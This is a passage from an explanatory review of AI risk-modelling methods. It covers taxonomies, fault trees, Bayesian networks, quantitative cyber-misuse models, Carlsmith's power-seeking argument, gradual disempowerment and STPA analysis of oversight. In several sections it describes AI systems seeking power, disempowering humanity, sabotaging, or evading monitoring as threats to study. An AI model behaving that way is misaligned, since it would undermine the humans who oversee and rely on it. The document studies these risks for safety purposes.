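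*Astra* (2026), a paper on AI risk assessment, also has a "Causal Taxonomy" of timing, entity and intent. For example, if a system malfunctions because its designers adapted it poorly to local conditions, the taxonomy lists the AI system as the responsible entity. The description of this example shows that better work by the designers would have prevented the failure, but the label leaves that out.

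The Repository presents its Causal Taxonomy as covering what comes before a risk and its Domain Taxonomy as covering the resulting harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two are not cleanly separated, because some domains, such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations", can also be causes. The subdomains support this criticism. Environmental harm is an effect, but competition between developers and governance failure are mainly causes of other harms. If competition led a company to release a model with dangerous biological capabilities, and terrorists then used it to make a weapon, that single chain of events would touch at least three subdomains. An analyst could mistake these stages of one pathway for separate risks.

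Gipiškis and colleagues propose separate taxonomies for harms and for sources of risk. This is an improvement, but they still don't separate the two completely, because their list of harms includes autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which are means of causing harm. They also admit that an AI system's capabilities can be hard to distinguish from its inadequacies, since a model that produces falsehoods could be good at fiction or bad at telling the truth.

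Adding more labels describes a risk in more detail but doesn't explain how it leads to harm. In Chin's table, weapons risks and cyber offence share six of seven labels and differ only in entity, although a weapons attack requires a physical agent and a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. Chin also says that AI-enabled surveillance by authoritarian regimes has similar dimensions to weapons risks but a very different pathway, and therefore draws the pathways separately.

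### One crash in five classifications

On 6 May 2010, US shares abruptly lost about $1 trillion in value and recovered, all in less than half an hour. According to the official investigation that Chin cites, somebody placed a very large order to sell contracts tied to a share index, and high-frequency trading algorithms then sold as well. Several writers on AI risk use this "Flash Crash" as an example. In the table below, the first three labels come from these writers, and the other two follow from the published definitions.

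| Classification | Label for the Flash Crash |
|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | System failure, in which parts that work as intended interact badly |
| Chin | Precedent for gradual loss of control |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI or "other", unintentional, after deployment; multi-agent risks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race or organisational risk |

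Chin points out that the shift to automated trading took years, which helps explain a label that can seem odd for a crash that lasted minutes. The crash fits two labels in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, because traders competed for speed and the crash was also an accident in a complex system.

The five labels draw attention to different features, but someone who accepted all of them still couldn't predict whether prices would have crashed without the large order or with half as many high-frequency traders, or whether a short pause in trading would have stopped the fall. The investigation's finding is more useful here because it identifies an order and a reaction, and an analyst could remove either from a simulation and see what happens. Another large order on another day might have had the same effect, depending on how the algorithms responded to falling prices.

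### Why analysts still need taxonomies

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommends that AI developers classify risks. Risk assessment in these industries identifies risks before analysing their causes and likelihood. A classification belongs to the first step, so it is unfair to criticise it for not explaining causes or likelihood. It can reveal blind spots, give managers and researchers a shared picture of the risks, and supply material for other techniques.

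In the fishbone method, analysts start from an accident and work backwards, repeatedly asking "why?" within categories such as equipment, people and management. If they leave out a category, they miss all the causes in it, so a poor taxonomy can damage the causal analysis that follows. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also uses a taxonomy as a starting point. Assessors begin with its example hazards and must add others to suit the system they are studying. In Kaplan and Garrick's approach, each new scenario found this way moves out of the "other" entry, which covers the scenarios not yet identified.

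Classifications also reveal gaps. Koessler and Schuett describe a table by Google DeepMind researchers that sorts accounts of catastrophic accidents by the source of an AI system's misalignment and the path to disaster. The researchers found no account of several systems interacting disastrously because each had learned the wrong goal in training. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of the frameworks they collected mention risks from interactions between AI systems, although simpler algorithms had already interacted badly in the 2010 Flash Crash.

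Comparing two taxonomies can reveal other gaps. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compared the Repository's subdomains with a taxonomy derived from Reddit posts. The Reddit taxonomy had nothing on AI welfare and only partly covered dangerous capabilities. This is probably because people tend to post about harms they have experienced or heard of, and few have encountered an AI-assisted weapon. A developer that relied on users' complaints to find risks might miss the most severe ones.

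Koessler and Schuett warn that classifications take a long time to build and are rarely complete, so they advise companies to keep at least two for catastrophic risks. If a cell is empty, researchers may have overlooked the combination, or it may be impossible. The only way to find out is to try to describe, step by step, how such a harm could happen.

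## How does a causal model trace the steps from an AI capability to harm?

To judge whether an AI capability could lead to a catastrophe, researchers have to describe step by step how it would happen. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have described accidents this way for decades, and AI risk researchers have borrowed most of their methods from them. They draw a diagram of the steps and how they connect, then estimate how likely each step is. They use the diagram to find where a safeguard could break the sequence, and the estimates to judge how much difference it would make.

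### Trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and asks what could cause it. The analyst joins the causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary, or with an OR gate if any one of them is enough. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, and stops when the causes are simple enough to estimate.

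The condition for the terrorists' biological weapon, (F or W) and S, is already a small fault tree, with F for evading the filters, W for stealing the weights and S for laboratory skill. Engineers use the term "minimal cut sets" for the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm. This tree has two, F with S and W with S. To put invented numbers on the tree, let F have a probability of 30 per cent, W 10 per cent and S 5 per cent, and let the three be independent:

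P(F or W) = 0.3 + 0.1 − (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.37

P(success) = 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.0185

The terrorists have a chance of just under 2 per cent. Perfect filters would cut it to 0.5 per cent, while halving the chance that they have the laboratory skill would cut it to about 0.9 per cent. With these figures the filters help more, because theft, the one route they leave open, is fairly unlikely.

The AND and OR gates in a tree have to be grouped carefully. Touzet and colleagues, who review these techniques and suggest how each could apply to AI, sketch a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They list four causes in a row and join them with one AND and two ORs. Read literally, the last OR means that a platform's recommendation algorithm could destabilise the election merely by amplifying the content, whether or not the fakes were convincing. Anyone estimating the risk would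 first have to decide how to group the causes.

An event tree runs forwards from a single initiating event. In another of their examples, a developer releases a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes and lacks adequate safeguards. Do criminals adapt it for attacks? If so, do existing defences detect the new method? If they don't, do the attackers get into critical infrastructure? Each question splits the tree in two, and the branches end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The tree also includes the branches on which little happens, so an analyst can't easily forget that most releases of a risky model might end harmlessly.

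A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree at a critical event in the middle. For AI, that event might be people losing effective control of a powerful agent. The left side shows its possible causes, such as a system that only appears to share its developers' goals, and the barriers that might prevent it, such as tools for inspecting what goes on inside the model. The right side shows the consequences, such as the system acquiring resources, and the barriers that might limit the damage, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram makes it obvious when all the barriers are on one side, for example when a plan includes ways to prevent the loss of control but none to limit the damage afterwards.

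All three diagrams treat a step as something that either happens or doesn't, and they poorly represent feedback, in which a later step changes an earlier one. They can also miss accidents in which no component fails. Systems-theoretic process analysis is designed to find such accidents by studying a system as a set of control loops. Touzet and colleagues imagine an automated filter that approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human who could overrule it is delayed. An analyst looking only for failed components might overlook the delay.

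### A published pathway

Chin draws pathways for six catastrophic risks, including the gradual loss of control. In the loss-of-control pathway, the hazard is AI with general capabilities. Because the systems are useful, people adopt them widely. They then displace workers from economically viable jobs. The displaced workers can't afford what they need to survive, and humans eventually lose their autonomy.

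Measures at the start of the pathway are hard to justify because most people want capable AI. Chin therefore focuses mostly on later measures, which manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people can meet their needs.

The chain is also weak at the step from job loss to destitution, which follows only if nobody supports the people who lose their jobs. An economy run largely by AI might be rich enough to support everyone. An event tree would branch on whether governments redistribute the gains. If they do, people might still lose political influence, but by a different route and with different remedies. Chin acknowledges that each pathway covers only one scenario and assigns no probabilities, so this one can't be used to judge how serious the weakness is.

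Chin's pathway for cyber offence is even shorter. A model has offensive capabilities, somebody carries out an attack, and the attack damages infrastructure or supply chains. The middle step contains all the difficulties an attacker would meet, so an analyst has to break it into smaller steps to estimate how much AI helps.

### Three steps that 10 per cent can pass

Suppose an attack has three steps, and 10 per cent of attackers can pass each one. If passing one step doesn't change an attacker's chance of passing the others, the share who succeed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. But if the same skilled 10 per cent pass every step, 1 in 10 succeeds, which is 100 times as many. Testing each step separately cannot show which answer is right, because the pass rate for each step is the same in both cases.

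Multiplication is still correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

P(all three) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

For the skilled group, the calculation is 0.1 × 1 × 1. It is therefore useful to ask how many of the people who complete the first step would also complete the second.

A Bayesian network is a way of keeping track of such dependencies. It is a diagram in which each node is an event or a condition, each arrow shows that one affects another, and a table of conditional probabilities goes with each node. Here the analyst could add a node for skill, with arrows to all three steps. Say that 10 per cent of attackers are skilled and pass each step 55 per cent of the time, while the rest pass each step only 5 per cent of the time. Overall, 10 per cent still pass any given step, since 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. The share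 who pass all three is:

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

This is about 1 in 60, well between the two extremes. New evidence can also change the network's estimates. An attacker who has passed the first step has a 55 per cent chance of being skilled, so their chance of passing the second is about 1 in 3 rather than 1 in 10.

The effect of AI depends on which step it helps with. In the next table, 90 per cent of attackers pass the first step, 50 per cent the second and 2 per cent the third. The last column assumes that everyone who can pass a harder step can also pass the easier ones.

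| What AI does | Pass rates | Success if steps are independent | Success if the same people pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90%, 50%, 2% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Adds ten points to the easiest step | 100%, 50%, 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Adds ten points to the hardest step | 90%, 50%, 12% | 5.4% | 12% |

Adding the same ten percentage points hardly changes the number of successes on the easy step but multiplies it sixfold on the hard one. If the steps are independent, help with one step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the share of attackers who already pass that step. The limit is 1.1 for the first step here and 50 for the third. Help with an easy step may still increase the danger by saving attackers time, which lets them make more attempts.

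Dependence between steps also affects uplift. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of attackers could pass each step. If a chatbot got every attacker through the first step and the steps were independent, the success rate would rise tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the same skilled people passed every step, the success rate wouldn't rise at all, because the unskilled attackers would still fail at the second step. A trial of the first step alone would show the same uplift in both cases.

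### Where the numbers come from

Some steps have a historical record. For the others, analysts ask experts, and the main difficulty is getting honest, independent answers. People tend to overrate kinds of failure that have recently been in the news, and in a meeting they may defer to whoever is most confident. The Delphi method reduces these problems by collecting estimates privately, showing the experts a summary of each other's reasons, and letting them revise their answers.

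Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They link each question to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models. They ask experts how likely it is that criminals with full access to a model could complete a given step of an attack, if a certain benchmark task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. The experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

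As a check, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and used figures for attacks without AI, which a specialist can know a good deal about. The same check would not work on estimates for future AI, because there are no correct figures to falsify.

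Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. A computer draws a random value for each factor, with likelier values coming up more often, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution that shows how often the harm exceeds a given amount. Multiplying the best guesses would hide the cases in which several factors turn out badly at once. The simulation adds no new information, so inaccurate ranges will make the distribution inaccurate too.

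### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

The most detailed published application of these methods to AI comes from SaferAI, the research organisation where Touzet and most of the co-authors work. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best units of leading states. Each model estimates the expected yearly damage as a product of four factors:

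yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They broke the probability of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. An attacker has to succeed at every tactic included in a model. Experts estimate the probability of success at each tactic assuming the attacker has succeeded at the one before it, which deals with the main problem in the three-step example.

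The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies shows how the calculation works without AI. It has ten criminal groups of about ten people, and each group makes 200 attempts a year. Running malicious code on the victim's system succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and each of the other steps succeeds 60 to 90 per cent of the time, but an attempt must pass every step, so only 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, because only 30 per cent of victims are assumed to pay the ransom.

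10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers compared this estimate with what they knew about criminals' earnings. The estimate implies a gross income of about $210,000 a year for each member of a group. Across all the criminals in this line of work, it implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The comparison shows that the total is plausible, but not that each factor is right, because overestimating the number of attempts and underestimating the success rate could cancel out.

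To add AI, the authors used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Just for this one ransomware model, each expert faced 50 separate estimates, so for the other eight the authors relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five different specialists. They also had it estimate the ransomware model, to compare its answers with the experts'. These are its results for that model, with everything combined by simulation:

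| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly damage | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A system that can solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates were close to Claude's, differing by under 6 per cent on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The eight models without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

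In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across the models. Expected damage fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so left out the most damaging cases, lowering the average. The fall is hard to believe, because skilled attackers could stop using AI if it hindered them.

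The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. The calculation could include filters as one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets past them. The paper leaves this factor out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading AI models. It advises against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025. The structure is more useful than the totals. For example, the final step of encrypting a victim's files already works 80 per cent of the time, so even perfect help with it could raise the number of successful attacks by a quarter at most.

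### Carlsmith's six premises

The cyber models have a baseline because criminals attacked companies long before AI could help them. No such record exists for an AI takeover, and Chin observes that arguments for a sudden loss of control usually leave out the concrete physical steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

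| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but are still attractive to deploy | 40% |
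| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

One objection is that dividing an argument into many premises can make its conclusion seem too unlikely, because people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Six premises at 90 per cent each, multiplied together, give only 53 per cent. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The warning is fair, but a critic still has to say which of Carlsmith's premises deserves a higher probability.

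A related objection is that the product covers only one route to catastrophe. People might also slowly lose control to systems that never seek power, or someone might use an obedient system to seize power. A reader who takes Carlsmith's 5 per cent as the total risk from AI will therefore underestimate that risk.

Sceptics think the figures are too high. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that although power would be useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that a system would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. The fifth premise is also open to doubt, because a disaster costing a trillion dollars would alarm governments and companies and give them strong reasons to shut the systems down. The 40 per cent estimate depends largely on whether they could do so in time.

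The result is sensitive to modest disagreements about the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2 per cent. When outside reviewers of the argument gave their own probabilities, their totals ranged from a tiny fraction of 1 per cent to more than three-quarters. An average of such different totals would mean little, but because the reviewers gave a probability for each premise, readers can see which premises they disagree on.

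### How much the estimates can bear

Every causal model leaves out some pathways, and breaking a pathway into finer steps can make this worse, as Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper. An expert who estimates how often state hackers get into a network can draw on all they know about past break-ins, including methods that nobody has listed. Once the analyst divides the break-in into particular methods, the estimate no longer covers the unlisted ones. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the parts, so the combined figure may describe no attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when there are good data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. This helps with unlisted ways of doing familiar things, but their models still leave out entirely new kinds of attack and harms that nobody has thought of.

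Numbers can also look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. For example, the ransomware model's estimate of the ransom depends on Cybench, which tests puzzles in cryptography and similar skills, although the modelers admit that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. The simulation still produces a value for the ransom at every level of AI ability. The experts also estimated average damage, which is hard to judge when a few rare attacks may cause most of the harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which are less likely to mislead but less useful for choosing between two safeguards if both leave the risk in the same band.

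The experts on the ransomware model disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some disagreements were substantive. Several experts thought AI would bring in new attackers by doing the technical work for them. Others replied that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, since LockBit, a well-known gang, had asked recruits for a deposit of one bitcoin. A study of how gangs recruit might settle this, but better hacking benchmarks would not. Other differences looked more like mistakes. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

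People usually defend such estimates by saying that they can be corrected. If a company writes that a model could "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays level, somebody has to revise the estimate, and a model with separate factors shows which factors to check. Readers can correct Carlsmith's argument in the same way. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain can replace their probabilities of 65 and 80 per cent with 100, leave the rest alone, and get an overall probability of about 10 per cent.

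This defence is strongest for harms that happen often. Thousands of ransomware attacks take place every year, though even their record is incomplete, because many victims don't report them and failed attacks leave little trace. For an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, researchers can't wait for the final outcome to check the estimate. They can check only some of the earlier steps, such as whether novices complete laboratory work with a model's help or whether models seek power in tests. Estimates for the last steps, which matter most for the size of the disaster, still rest on judgement. An explicit figure is better than a vague word there because others can see the judgement and dispute it, but it should be trusted less than a figure that has been corrected many times against real events.

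### How developers' risk modelling scored

Developers publish much less than this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. On risk modelling, Meta scored highest with 41 per cent, followed by xAI with 31 per cent. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent.

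Meta earned its score by committing to map the causal pathways that could lead to each catastrophic outcome on its list, and by describing a concrete scenario for each. xAI divided developing a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help into five steps, which the graders considered the best practice in the industry. No company published probabilities or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA had a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither connected these ratings to a pathway. None of the twelve companies firmly committed to using the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to update its risk models.

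Some developers instead rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues maintain that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because the people who write safety cases look for evidence that the system is safe and have less reason to search for every way it could do harm. A risk model can supply part of the evidence for a safety case.

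The grades have their own limits. SaferAI, which produced them, promotes the quantitative approach that the criteria reward, and it helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues graded only the framework documents, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Graders who also consider a company's other publications and conduct reach different results. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall and Meta 5, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Their grades also cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's 2026 risk report. That report set out eight pathways to sabotage and rated their combined risk in words. A low score may therefore mean that a company models risks privately. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires it to estimate the likelihood of severe harm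 once safeguards are in place, but outsiders haven't seen that estimate and so can't correct it.

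## How are separate causes of catastrophe modelled when they act on one another?

Fault trees, event trees and pathway diagrams usually follow one harm at a time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* observes that this limits what analysts can learn about how risks combine. An analyst might carefully estimate one pathway for the theft of a model's weights and another for sabotage by the model, without noticing that the same rushed release schedule makes both more likely.

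### Four forms of interaction

A common cause can weaken several safeguards at once. Competition is the usual example. A company that fears a rival will release first may shorten its tests, postpone security work and neglect its monitoring. Safeguards that look separate then fail together, just as one attacker's skill can make every step of an attack succeed. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Another safeguard run by the same hurried staff would add little, but an agreement between rivals to slow down could strengthen all the safeguards.

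The common cause can also lie inside one company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI company that uses an AI agent to write its code. Over several months, staff grant the agent more exceptions to its permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more and more code without adding reviewers. Each change is reasonable, but they all reduce oversight of the agent, and they all result from pressure to work faster and growing trust in the agent.

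In amplification, one development makes other dangers larger or faster, even if it does no harm itself. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could speed up progress enough to make all the other threats it lists develop very quickly. Suppose AI able to help design a new pathogen is four years away, and safeguards against it will take three. If AI progress doubles in speed, the capability arrives in two years and the safeguards are a year late, unless automation speeds up the work on safeguards too. Scoring each threat separately, by the deaths it causes directly, would put automated research near the bottom.

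Feedback occurs when an effect returns to change its own cause. The coding agent in Carlucci and colleagues' example writes code, tests and documentation, and later reads them as background for its next task. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias gradually enters the tests that should catch it. How far such a loop goes depends on its strength. If each round passes on a fraction g of the previous change, an initial change x grows to:

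x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

The final change is twice the initial one when g is 0.5 and ten times the initial one when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Feedback can also be balancing, as when an accident makes a company more careful. The final change is then smaller than the initial one.

Small harms can also accumulate without affecting one another. AI-generated fake videos might reduce people's trust in official announcements, while automation strains public budgets and a series of minor cyberattacks exhausts the engineers who repair power grids. A long power cut that the country could once have handled then becomes a disaster. An investigator who looked only for the triggering event would blame the power cut and miss the earlier harms.

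### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, which the paper develops, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

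| Premise | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | One misaligned superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, because the system can reach all critical infrastructure | Selectively, through groups of connected institutions |
| How it grows | The system uses each gain in power to gain more | Problems from different areas meet and make one another worse |
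| Why nothing corrects it | Nothing constrains the system's growing influence | Each disruption reduces society's ability to recover from the next |

The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence, which makes its first premise easier to accept. Its last premise is harder to accept because societies sometimes come out of a shock stronger. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators made banks hold more capital.

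Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, AI-generated fakes have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people stop believing their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario would support the hypothesis better if its trigger were smaller. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy one. A better illustration would have the same modest shock hit two societies and destroy only the weakened one.

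One objection to the theory is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so closely connected that a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This shows that a collapse could be global but not that it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Another objection is that nobody could track and predict so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes the theory more realistic, and that regulators in each sector could share data and watch for warning signs. But they would need to know how much erosion is too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later research.

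If the hypothesis is right, studying social harms and existential risks separately is a mistake. Misinformation and surveillance would be early steps toward catastrophe, and people who work on them would already be reducing existential risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Their argument has six claims:

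1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
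5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people will lose the power to influence events and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to labour, and a government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by taxes on AI companies. Norway is a partial counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil. Good institutions can evidently outlast the economic need for citizens'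 cooperation, but it is unclear for how long, especially if AI also does the work of officials and soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider what happens if governments share the gains from AI with people who lose their jobs, a case missing from Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control. They argue that redistribution shifts the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for money instead of the state depending on them. People could live comfortably and still lose their influence, which the paper calls "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", they can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

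*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mainly criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People also act on what they expect to happen. If a bank's customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could similarly cause upheaval long before AI systems have the powers people fear.

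Jedlička overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions. They argue that AI would weaken each of these, because strikers have little leverage when machines can do their jobs, and a state with advanced surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. But they don't estimate how quickly this would happen, and the outcome depends on it. Workers have the most leverage while AI can replace only a few of them, but at that stage most have little reason to strike. The dispute is about whether g in the formula above stays below 1, and nobody has measured g.

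### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Kasirzadeh writes about whole societies, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but safety researchers have studied interactions for much longer in individual power stations and aircraft. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory Chin applies to AI, argued that disasters are to be expected in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. Tight coupling means that one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to step in. In systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, even if each part seems to work as intended. Perrow called these disasters "normal accidents".

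*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives an example from electricity grids, where AI agents that trade power could act as a herd and make prices unstable. On Perrow's view, an extra safeguard can make such a system worse because it adds another part that interacts with the rest. Loosening the coupling, for instance with a compulsory pause in trading, helps even if nobody knows which interaction will cause the next accident. Perrow's theory has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so it explains past accidents more easily than it predicts new ones.

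Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions in advance. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands or decisions that would be dangerous in a particular situation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that such an action can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

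Take an invented company that sells synthetic DNA and uses an AI system to screen its orders. The system passes harmless orders and flags doubtful ones for a biosecurity officer, who can put them on hold. To avoid annoying customers, the company automatically ships any flagged order after two days unless the officer has stopped it. STPA has four steps:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is an outbreak caused by DNA that the company sold. The hazard is that it ships a dangerous sequence to someone who should not have it.
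2. *Draw the control structure.* The officer controls shipping by placing holds, and the screening system tells the officer which orders need attention. Managers set the two-day rule and decide how many officers to employ.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* *From Silos to Systems* (2024) divides the description of each one into five parts: the controller, the action, the way in which it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. Here the officer places a hold too late, when more orders are waiting than one person can read in two days, and the company ships a dangerous sequence.
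4. *Work out how this could happen.* Suppose the officer can read 50 orders a day and the system flags 40. The company then installs a more sensitive system that flags 60. The backlog grows by ten orders a day and reaches two days' work after ten days. From then on, one flagged order in six ships unread.

No part of the process has failed, since the new screening system is better than the old one, the officer works at full speed and the shipping software follows its rule. But suppose the old system flagged 90 per cent of dangerous orders, the new one flags 99 per cent, and the officer stops every dangerous order they read. The share of dangerous orders that the company ships rises from 10 per cent to 17.5 per cent, even though a test of the screening system alone would have shown an improvement.

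Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to the coding agent, using what AI companies have published about their controls. They found that oversight staff might shut an agent down only after it had produced something dangerous, because the warning reached them late or the decision took too long. They also found that the published frameworks specify who can expand a model's deployment but not who can cut it back.

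The study could not establish whether these problems occur in practice, and it doesn't rank them by likelihood or severity. Other analysts could have drawn the control structure differently. The method that revealed the gradual weakening of controls assumes that nobody is trying to defeat them, so a model that deliberately evaded monitoring would need a separate analysis. The results are most useful as a list of things for a company to check against its own records.

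### When a diagram becomes an explanation

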